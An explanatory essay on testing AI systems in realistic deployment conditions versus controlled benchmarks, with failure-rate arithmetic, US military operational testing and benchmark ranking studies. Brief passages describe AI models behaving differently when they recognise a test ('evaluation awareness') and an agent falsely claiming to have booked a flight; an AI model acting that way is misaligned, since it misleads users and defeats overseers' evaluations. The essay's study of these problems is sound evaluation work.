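# Testing AI systems under realistic deployment conditions rather than idealised benchmarks

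## How a test setting can differ from the setting of use

Developers test AI systems before release, mostly with benchmarks. An idealised benchmark is a fixed set of clean, fully specified tasks, run in a controlled setting and scored automatically. In deployment, real people use the system for real tasks with real consequences. They leave out details of what they want, they write in languages the test did not include, and some of them want the system to fail. A booking site may also go down halfway through a task. Testing under realistic conditions means including such circumstances in the test. Software engineers and armed forces debated how realistic tests should be long before language models existed, and the debate is now active in AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", because results before release do not reliably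 predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

### Model, harness, tasks and scoring

An AI evaluation includes a model and a harness. The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces text or actions. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. In an assistant that books flights, the harness gives the model the airline's rules, a way to query and change the reservations database, and a record of the conversation so far. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an "agent" (a model that works through many steps with tools) is testing the harness and model together. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a science benchmark. The same model scored 95% after staff fixed faults in the tasks and scoring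 and moved it to a less restrictive harness. Because these changes were made together, the scores don't show how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness.

A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A model's results vary from run to run, so evaluators usually set each task several times. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters to a customer who needs it to work every day. A program, another model with a rubric, or a person scores each attempt. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, so benchmarks rely on them. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) credits benchmarks with making comparisons between models consistent and reproducible. In a January 2026 notice of draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark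 Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST describes benchmarks as common and useful when time, expertise or money is short, but says they cannot meet every objective of evaluation.

A condition is a feature of the setting that can change the outcome, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a jammed signal. Coverage is the share of the conditions met in use that a test includes. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto a US government catalogue of occupations and work activities. Together, the benchmarks reached 56.5% of the occupational domains and 85.4% of the skills. SWE-bench, a well-known collection of real programming problems, reached 13.0% of the domains by itself.

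### Four ways a test can mislead

A test may leave out a condition that occurs in use. For example, a customer may write in Chinese to an assistant whose tools expect English. The assistant may understand the request and pick the right tool but fill in the fields in Chinese, which makes the call invalid. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) cites figures on this from an earlier multilingual study. GPT-5's error rate in tool calls was 13.5% for English instructions and 28.5% for Chinese ones, while Qwen3-Next-80B's was 5.5% for English and 46.5% for Chinese. Of the five models compared, GPT-5 ranked fourth in English and first in Chinese, so a company that chose a model for Chinese customers by the English results would have passed over the best of the five for those customers. These are older models, and newer ones may well make fewer such errors. Liu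 and colleagues also want evaluators to add typing mistakes, tools that time out and data that arrives incomplete.

A test can include every condition found in use and still get their proportions wrong. An assistant with web access has to decide whether a question needs a search (the weather) or not (who founded Apple). If nine in ten test questions need a search, an assistant that always searches scores 90%, but users who mostly ask the other kind of question wait for searches they don't need. Anthropic encountered this problem while building search into its own product and wrote test questions of both kinds. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management, where they class 88% of the work as digital, supplied 1.4% of the examples, and legal work 0.3%. These figures establish a mismatch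 with the labour market but only suggest one with deployment, because programmers may well give agents more work than managers do.

A system can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". Suppose a customer-service assistant receives a complaint from "Test User", account number 12345, with a neatly worded dilemma about a refund. A model that responds to these signs of a test may follow the refund rules strictly here but cut corners with a real customer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from deployment. Experiments are needed to determine whether this changes how they behave.

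Finally, the score may measure the wrong outcome. A flight-booking agent can say "Your flight has been booked" without having booked it, and a grader that looks only at the conversation will pass it. The traveller needs a reservation in the database, and Anthropic advises checking for that. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, so a summary of a prescription could score well and get the dose wrong. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that such metrics reward resemblance to a reference instead of success for the user. A test can also fail a system that served the user well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that was better for the customer than the expected answer.

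### The failure rate as a weighted sum

How much a missing condition matters is a question of arithmetic. Divide use into conditions that do not overlap, so that every request falls under exactly one of them. Then

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of use that falls under condition $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate in that condition. Software engineers call the list of shares the operational profile, a notion that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits to Musa's work of 1993. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the sum for software in general and argues that the same reasoning should govern claims about language models. A test applies shares of its own, $q_k$, and yields $\sum_k q_k f_k$. The test therefore misses the rate in use by

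$$F_{\text{use}} - F_{\text{test}} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, f_k .$$

Suppose 60% of requests in use are clear, and the system fails on 5% of them. Another 30% are vague, and the system fails on 20% of those. In the remaining 10%, a tool is broken, and the system fails on 60%. A test of clear requests alone gives a failure rate of 5%, but the rate in use is 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

| What the test contains | Failure rate it yields |
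|---|---|
| Clear requests only | 5% |
| Clear and vague requests, two to one as in use | 10% |
| Clear requests and broken tools, six to one as in use | 12.9% |
| All three, in their shares of use | 15% |
| All three, in equal numbers | 28.3% |

Broken tools are a third as common as vague requests but add the same six points to the overall failure rate, so a tester who can add only one of these conditions will get a more accurate estimate by adding broken tools. Testing equal numbers of cases from each condition gives an estimate that is far too high. A tester who has kept the results for each condition separate can easily correct this by weighting them by their shares of use, which gives the correct rate of 15%. Zhao describes a version of this method in which testers deliberately include failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and correct for it afterwards.

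This correction is impossible for a condition with share zero in the test, because there is no measured $f_k$ to multiply. The tester who tried only clear requests knows that they contribute 3 percentage points to the failure rate in use. The other 40% of use could add between 0 and 40 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. Testing ten thousand more clear requests would not narrow this range. The tester can assume a failure rate for the missing condition, for example from experience with similar systems, but the estimate then rests on that assumption and not on the test.

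A test can cover most use and still miss many of the failures. A test of only clear and vague requests covers two of the three conditions and 90% of use, but omits the condition that produces 40% of the failures. The difference between failure rates of 5% and 15% also has a larger effect when a user needs several successes in a row. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, under a given operational profile. If failures are independent, a system that fails 5% of the time completes ten tasks without a failure about 60% of the time, while one that fails 15% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

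A small experiment with real models shows how a test can miss failures when it leaves out a kind of case found in use. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. On substances with a single statement, none of the models failed in a combined 58 runs. On substances with several, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. A test using only single-statement substances would have found no failures in any model. If 80% of use falls in the harder group, as the authors assume, the weakest model's raw failure rate is about 34%. The study used just nine substances, two of them in the easy group, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

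Before release, there is no record of use from which to estimate the share of requests that fall under each condition. Even with a record, the shares remain uncertain. Tunctürk and colleagues give each share as an interval. If $m$ of $M$ logged requests fall under a condition, its share lies between $m/(M+s)$ and $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ is a small number fixed in advance. With 100 logged requests and $s = 2$, a condition that appears in none of them gets a share between zero and about 2%. This keeps the condition in the calculation, but only if someone has thought to include it.

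The share of each condition also differs between users. The example system would fail 29% of the time for someone with 20% clear requests, 50% vague ones and 30% broken tools, but 5% of the time for someone who writes clearly and whose tools always work. Zhao concludes that anyone who claims a system is reliable has to say for which users and under what conditions.

The boundaries between conditions are also unclear. A vague request combined with a broken tool needs its own category, and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Cases within a category may still differ in ways nobody thought to separate. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, by as much as 76 percentage points.

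Missing conditions and wrong proportions are errors in the shares. Evaluation awareness and a wrong score distort the measured failure rates, which reweighting cannot correct. If the system in the example fails on 5% of vague requests under test but 20% in use, a test with all three conditions in the right proportions gives an overall failure rate of 10.5%, and nothing in the results gives the tester reason to doubt it.

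### Doctrine as a kind of test suite

Armed forces and other large organisations base their training, equipment and plans on doctrine, their official account of how they will operate, so doctrine determines which environments they prepare for. An army whose doctrine assumes that satellite navigation will work might train its units with working receivers, buy weapons that need the signal, and hold exercises without jamming. It would then find out how often its forces fail under jamming only when an enemy jammed the signal.

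Like doctrine, a developer's test suite encodes which environments the developer prepares for. It also affects what the developer builds, since, as Wang and colleagues observe, benchmarks shape both the tasks on which developers train agents and the settings in which they evaluate them. But a test suite is mainly a measuring instrument, while doctrine is also a set of instructions that thousands of people have learned to follow. Armies also face opponents who choose the conditions, and AI systems with hostile users are in a similar position. In the example, an opponent who could break the tools at will would push the failure rate from 15% towards 60%, whatever the shares had been in peacetime.

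When an organisation has left an environment out of its tests or doctrine, the first question is whether the omission hid failures, which depends on how often the environment occurs and how badly the system performs in it. Another is whether the environment was foreseeable, meaning that people in the organisation knew about it, or had records of it, before the failure. A third is what including it would have required. A developer needs new tasks, computing time and labour for scoring, while an army may have to retrain its units and replace equipment it has only just bought.

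## The case for testing in the conditions of use

The surest way to learn how a system behaves in particular conditions is to test it in them. Several groups want evaluators to do this routinely, by giving an AI system the tools, safeguards and users it will have after release. They accept benchmarks as a starting point or as one kind of evidence among others, but object that buyers and commanders rely on the scores when deciding whether to deploy a system, even though the tests were run in settings very different from their own.

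### Access, users and field trials

A benchmark score usually describes a model, but customers use a product built around one. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, explains how the same weakness, such as making things up, can cause different failures in different products. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent that handles payments might issue the wrong refund or falsely claim to have issued one.

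The institute wants evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same filters, tools and services in place. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the test should include some. Tools should return what the real ones would, and evaluators should consider what happens when a tool returns malformed data or stops responding. The test also has to be isolated from live systems, so that a refund agent doesn't pay out real money. Test prompts should resemble the real work, so a system that writes medical notes should be given summaries of consultations, not multiple-choice questions. The institute would consider some failures unacceptable however good the average score, and developers would have to fix them and retest until they were gone.

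Testing an exact copy of the product still leaves out the people who use it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool. They want to measure this variety, which benchmarks treat as noise. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is developing a test environment with two parallel streams. In one, large panels of people work through a scenario with a commercial AI system however they like, and report when they became confused, ignored its advice or gave up. In the other, a script runs the same scenario automatically. Evaluators score both with the same rubrics. Since the system and scenario are the same, a difference between the streams points to the effect of real users, which a benchmark or an ordinary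 pilot project could not isolate. A freight company could use the comparison to decide which steps in routing and customer notification to automate, and which still need a dispatcher to check the result.

Watching people at work can also reveal effects that have little to do with whether the AI's answers are correct. Schwartz and Waters cite a field study of generative AI in a workplace, where employees took on more tasks and worked more intensely instead of saving time, as a manager who had seen only capability scores might have expected.

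*The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to war. A military planner has incomplete reports and an enemy that is trying to hide its intentions. A model could do very well on clean benchmark tasks and poorly under these conditions, and Jensen and Atalan worry that armed forces would then simply make bad decisions faster.

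Jensen and Atalan want the Pentagon to assess models as it would assess junior staff officers, by how well they interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They also propose "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. For example, one group of planners might prepare a supply route with an assistant and another without it, and evaluators would compare the time taken and the errors made. Some trials would take place in war games with several actors and degraded conditions. Jensen and Atalan searched a preprint repository and found that the number of studies of language-model benchmarks had grown from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, of which only about 2% concerned defence. This suggests that researchers have published little on military uses, but it doesn't measure how well models would perform in them.

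Benchmarks can also become less informative as developers optimise for them. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what matters once it becomes a target. Their example is Devin, a coding agent that had impressive results on SWE-bench but was uneven in hands-on trials. It failed unexpectedly with some software tools and got into slow, error-prone loops on complex problems. Devin was an early product, and critics are more likely to write about a high scorer that disappoints than about one that works, so the example can't show how common the problem is.

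Chowdhury and Kumar would borrow from user-experience research, where designers use different methods at different stages of a product's life. Red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, would come early because it shows what can go wrong. Benchmarks would come later, once the team knows what it needs to measure. Product and engineering teams would test each workflow before release and keep testing it in production. A test based on one company's workflow is also harder for a model's developer to train for than a public benchmark. Chowdhury and Kumar have a stake in this market because Chowdhury founded a company, Humane Intelligence, in 2025 to build infrastructure for such evaluations.

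### Operational testing in the US armed forces

The US armed forces have had an independent office for testing weapons under realistic conditions for more than forty years. Before that, according to a National Academies Press volume, the Deputy Secretary of Defense had told each service to assign its operational tests to a command independent of a weapon's developers and eventual users. In 1983, Congress went further and created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian appointed by the president.

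In an August 2026 letter quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross described the reasons for the office. The Senate voted 91–5 for it after scandals that included malfunctioning M-16 rifles in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. *Warren to Hegseth* (2025), from Warren's office, describes concern that the services weren't testing weapons adequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed to oversee them.

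The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". Developmental testing checks whether the equipment meets its technical specifications, which the developer's engineers can often do on a range they control. An engineer who knows a radio's quirks may get it to work every time. Operational testing has to establish whether a tired soldier with ordinary training can do the same in the rain, with whatever spare parts the unit has.

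Several rules keep the two kinds of test apart. The director may advise on developmental testing but not be responsible for it. Under a later section of the U.S. Code, employees of the weapon's contractor can't take part in the operational test of a major programme, except in roles they would also have in combat, such as maintenance. Contractors who helped develop the weapon can't set the criteria for judging it. Computer modelling and simulation alone do not count as an operational test.

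The director must also approve the plan and funding for a major programme's operational testing in writing before the testing can begin. Afterwards, the director sends the Secretary of Defense and Congress the same report on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable. The Pentagon can't make a final decision to take the weapon beyond its first, limited production run until that report arrives.

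Some of these rules have close counterparts in the AI proposals. Another section of the U.S. Code requires live-fire tests, in which testers fire at a vehicle loaded with the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat. Singapore AISI similarly wants evaluators to keep a product's real filters and tools in place. The secretary can waive live-fire tests that would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but has to tell Congress how the Pentagon will assess the weapon instead. In other respects, the military rules are stricter. If the rule on simulation applied to AI, a trial in which one model plays the customer and another plays the assistant would not be enough. None of the four AI proposals gives an independent evaluator the power to hold up a release.

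The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows what operational testing can find. In 2000, the director's office concluded that it "was not operationally suitable", mainly because of problems with reliability, maintenance, availability, human factors and working with other systems. Such faults show up when ordinary crews have to keep an aircraft flying day after day. A technical test of speed or lift would miss them, although the developer may have known of some already. Warren's office adds that the Pentagon kept flying the aircraft and that 64 service members eventually died in it. That total doesn't separate deaths caused by the reported faults from other deaths, so it doesn't show how much harm came from ignoring the test.

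### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or that the law did not require. It was to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, breaks down the civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
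|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's staff before the cut differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Depending on the starting figure, the order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian workforce. By January 2026, cyber assessment had recovered nearly all its posts, while land warfare had about a quarter.

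Hegseth's memo cited duplication and cost. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reported that an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, Hegseth argued for speed, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because soldiers who wait for a better weapon have to fight with the old one, so a delay for testing can also lead to deaths.

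Earlier evidence supports part of the case for reform. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon could speed up its purchases by doing more of this. But that is a reason to test earlier and more often, which still requires testers.

DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* says the office plans to "avoid redundancies" by using data from across a weapon's life, including developmental and contractor tests. This could reduce repeated trials, but it would also make the office more dependent on data from the companies that the law keeps out of the operational test. Its staff would need time and expertise to check that data.

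Warren complained in June 2025 that Hegseth had released no study to support the cut to the military testing office. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that money wasted on faulty weapons would eventually far exceed the savings. Whether that prediction is right depends on how many faults a smaller office misses, and there is little evidence on that so far.

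The 2026 audit shows a loss of capacity. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some programmes were removed because they had completed testing, been cancelled or been merged. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was one of the gaps in expertise. Staff also feared that the services could avoid some tests by buying weapons through a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route in February 2026.

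The auditors reported a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because they had been in effect for only about a year and test reports don't include faults that nobody tested for.

By late 2026, the dispute had moved on to the office's public annual reports. The office had removed them from its website, and readers now needed a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. That danger is plausible, since a list of a weapon's faults is useful to enemies as well as legislators. But the reports had also let taxpayers see whether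 weapons worked, and Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth in August to justify both the cuts and the secrecy.

Congress could still restore some of the office's standing. The reorganisation abolished its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. The auditors asked lawmakers to consider whether these posts should have senior rank. The House defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a section on the deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own bill in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

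### Testing military AI

The operational-test law applies to major weapon programmes, so it doesn't automatically cover a chatbot that helps staff officers write plans. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has published separate guidelines on testing AI models. CSIS calls them detailed but points out that they lack a working repository of benchmarks based on military tasks. Without that repository, each buyer has to build a new test or rely on the vendor's.

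The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes to fill this gap with tests throughout a system's life. Vendors would have to benchmark their products before the Pentagon awarded a contract. An internal team would then attack the system, using classified knowledge of likely threats that vendors don't have. Simulations would reproduce the conditions of particular regions and missions, and a central repository would store the results so that officials could follow a model's performance over time. Testing would continue after deployment because performance can drift, although nobody has yet established how often to test. The memo asks for $10 million on top of a $10 million budget for testing and research.

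Testing in the conditions of use also means testing people and AI together. In a US military research programme on autonomous air combat, test pilots could override the AI, and they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A benchmark of the AI alone would have measured only how well it flew without these interventions.

Pressure to adopt AI quickly works against these proposals. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) quotes a Pentagon strategy that describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins". The strategy tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and threatens to review resources for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Military exercises could serve as realistic tests, but a unit that may lose resources for using too little AI has less reason to report that the AI failed.

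### How a realistic test can be wrong

Clean tests are incomplete, but a realistic test can still give the wrong answer. FRAME's panel members know they are in a study, and they work on stand-in tasks for safety. They may check the AI's work more carefully than an employee with a deadline would. A simulated booking site will break down only in the ways its builders thought of.

A trial that is realistic for one group of users can also be misleading for another, because failure rates depend on the mix of requests. US law leaves the director to judge what makes combat conditions "realistic", which is one reason the director's independence matters so much. In FRAME's trials, sponsoring organisations would help design the scenarios, and a sponsor that has already bought the system may prefer scenarios in which it does well.

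Realistic trials also tend to be small, because they take people's time. If evaluators gave the example system from the previous section, which fails 15% of the time in use, 20 tasks in exactly the right proportions, they should expect three failures. But there is about an 18% chance that they would see one or none and conclude that the system fails at most 5% of the time. That estimate is no better than one from a test of clear requests alone, however large. With 200 realistic tasks, the measured failure rate would usually fall between 10% and 20%.

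Scoring is also harder in the field. Evaluators know the correct answers on a benchmark, but in a military operation, as Sullivan points out, nobody may ever establish whether the system identified a target correctly, and commanders are under pressure to count doubtful decisions as successes. Some firms now test products in combat through a Ukrainian programme called "Test in Ukraine". They get quick feedback under conditions that no test range could match, but Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences if a product fails.

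Finally, results from tests tailored to one setting are hard to compare with results from another. If a hospital and a bank each test an assistant with their own tools, users and standards of success, a higher score at the bank doesn't mean the bank has the better assistant. Singapore AISI lists this among the unsolved problems of its approach and calls for shared reporting standards.

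## The case for controlled benchmarks

Defenders of controlled benchmarks want evaluators to give every system the same tasks, environment and scoring so that buyers can compare the results. They accept that a score may overstate or understate how well a system would perform in a particular workplace. In return, other people can repeat the test, and a difference between two scores has fewer possible explanations.

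### Repeating a test and finding the cause

Some uses of a benchmark don't need a realistic score. Software engineers rerun old tests after a change to make sure they haven't broken anything, and AI developers do the same with benchmarks. El Filali and Bedar, who otherwise criticise fixed benchmarks, give the example of a small model that drops 20 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, after its developers refresh the training data. The developers know something has gone wrong, whatever MMLU measures. They couldn't be sure of this if they had also changed the questions or the harness.

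Finding the cause of a failure is harder on live websites. An agent that fails to buy a train ticket may have misread the page or planned badly, or the site may have been slow. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that always behave the same way, with 149 tasks to complete on them. They repeated every task under six disturbances, such as pop-ups, scrambled layouts and clicks that sometimes fail. Their results for eight models average 54% of the checkpoints within tasks passed on the clean sites and 40% on the disturbed ones. The human testers passed every checkpoint on both.

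Because only one thing changed at a time, the results also help identify causes. Two of the disturbances made some buttons require a double click, but only one of the two included a notice explaining this. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39% of checkpoints with the notice and 29% without it, so it could make some use of the written rule. GLM-4.6V passed about 21% either way. A field trial in which odd buttons, pop-ups and slow pages all occurred together could not have separated these effects. The experiment also shows that a controlled test can include messy conditions if the testers add them deliberately.

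Control doesn't guarantee that a test is repeatable, though. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks that ask agents to make programs run faster. Each task comes with a reference solution that is supposed to be measurably faster than the original program. The researchers ran these solutions three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The solutions met the benchmark's rules every time for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The median SWE-Perf solution changed the running time by 0.03%, far less than the ordinary variation between runs.

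These results are poor for the benchmarks, but they support one of the main arguments for using them, which is that outsiders can check them. Chen and colleagues could find the faults because the tasks, solutions and scoring rules were public, and they told the maintainers which tasks would not run. Outsiders can rarely check a company's private trial in this way, because they don't have access to its systems or its customers' conversations.

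### The ranking argument

A clean test can overstate how well every system will perform and still rank them correctly, which is often all a buyer needs. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems agrees with critics that benchmarks encourage gaming and narrow research, and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. He argues that benchmarks drove progress anyway because rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even when accuracies do not. As evidence, he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

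The most detailed evidence comes from older work on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, each on images like those it had learned from and on images that differed in some way, then plotted one accuracy against the other. The points usually fell close to a straight line. R² measures how close, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

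| Original test | New test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | A reconstruction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A reconstruction of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

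The line has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If $b$ is positive, the model with the higher old accuracy also has the higher new accuracy, whatever the value of $a$. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, a model at 80% falls to 63% and a model at 90% falls to 78%. Both original scores were far too high, but the better model is still better.

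The pattern can also fail completely. One of the datasets, Camelyon17, tests whether models can find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95% at the new one, so the new hospital could not have used the original scores to choose among them. Staining and imaging methods differ between hospitals, so this change of conditions was realistic and the developers could have expected it.

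#### Language models

Rankings of image classifiers were stable partly because the models had learned from the same data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites earlier research which found that they are stable only under that condition. Developers of language models each collect their own data from the web, so some models will have seen more material resembling a given test. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by cramming.

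One remedy is to give every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that benchmarks often give contradictory rankings of models as released, even when they are supposed to measure similar skills. After the extra training, the rankings largely agreed, and among models from the same family, strong disagreement turned into near-perfect agreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar method that needs no training data and that brought the rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together.

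This supports the idea that models have a common order of ability, but that order ranks them by potential. A customer who uses a model as released gets whatever preparation its developer gave it, so a model that was heavily prepared for the test may be the better choice for that customer.

Without equal preparation, agreement between benchmarks is moderate. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that some of these figures are high because the data include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Buyers usually choose between models of about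 the same age, so benchmarks may agree less on the models they are comparing.

#### Agents

Agents' rankings also remain more predictable than their scores when the harness changes. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used some of a benchmark's tasks to predict agents' results on the full benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the best methods kept a rank correlation of at least 0.90, even for agents with unfamiliar harnesses. Their R² for predicting scores fell from 0.90 to 0.65 with unfamiliar harnesses, and to 0.54 when Ndzomga split the agents at random. In the worst case, the methods still ordered 90% of agent pairs correctly. The simplest method removed 44–70% of the tasks by keeping only those that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved, because a task that every agent or no agent solves can't help to rank them.

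However, the sample and the full test came from the same benchmark, so this shows that a ranking is reproducible, not that it holds in actual use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result, with an average rank correlation of 0.932 from only 15 tasks per benchmark, and explicitly does not claim that the ranking is valid.

Comparisons between different tests are more informative, and the results are mixed. *AgentVQA* (2026) presents a fixed test of the visual skills that agents need. Its spatial planning questions ranked 12 models much as an interactive benchmark on physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895. AgentVQA's correlations with three general-purpose benchmarks were lower, at 0.44 to 0.67. A fixed test can apparently substitute for an interactive one if it covers the same kind of work.

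In StressWeb, 25 of the 28 pairs of models ranked in the same order on the clean sites as they did on average across the six disturbances. Some rankings changed more under individual disturbances. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth of eight on the clean sites to seventh on those with unannounced double clicks.

Other studies found less stable rankings. *WorkWorlds* (2026) built a simulated company before choosing the tasks, and compared it with smaller environments built around each task. Agents failed to reach the necessary evidence 175 times in the full company, compared with 63 in the smaller environments. The best agent changed in three of the eight tasks, although each of those comparisons rests on only 20 to 56 scored items per agent and condition. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models moved an average of six or seven places in the rankings between commonsense benchmarks and practical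 tasks. Some of the models dated from 2022 and 2023, and the study mixed raw models with ones trained to follow instructions, the kind of unequal preparation that Zhang and colleagues try to remove. Rankings also changed in RealSWE, a test of coding agents.

Models with similar scores are the most likely to change rank when the prompt changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of its prompts. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. The top and bottom groups stayed separate, while models in the middle swapped ranks over differences of one or two hundredths of a point. A public office could reasonably use such a test to reject the weakest models, but not to choose between the fifth and sixth.

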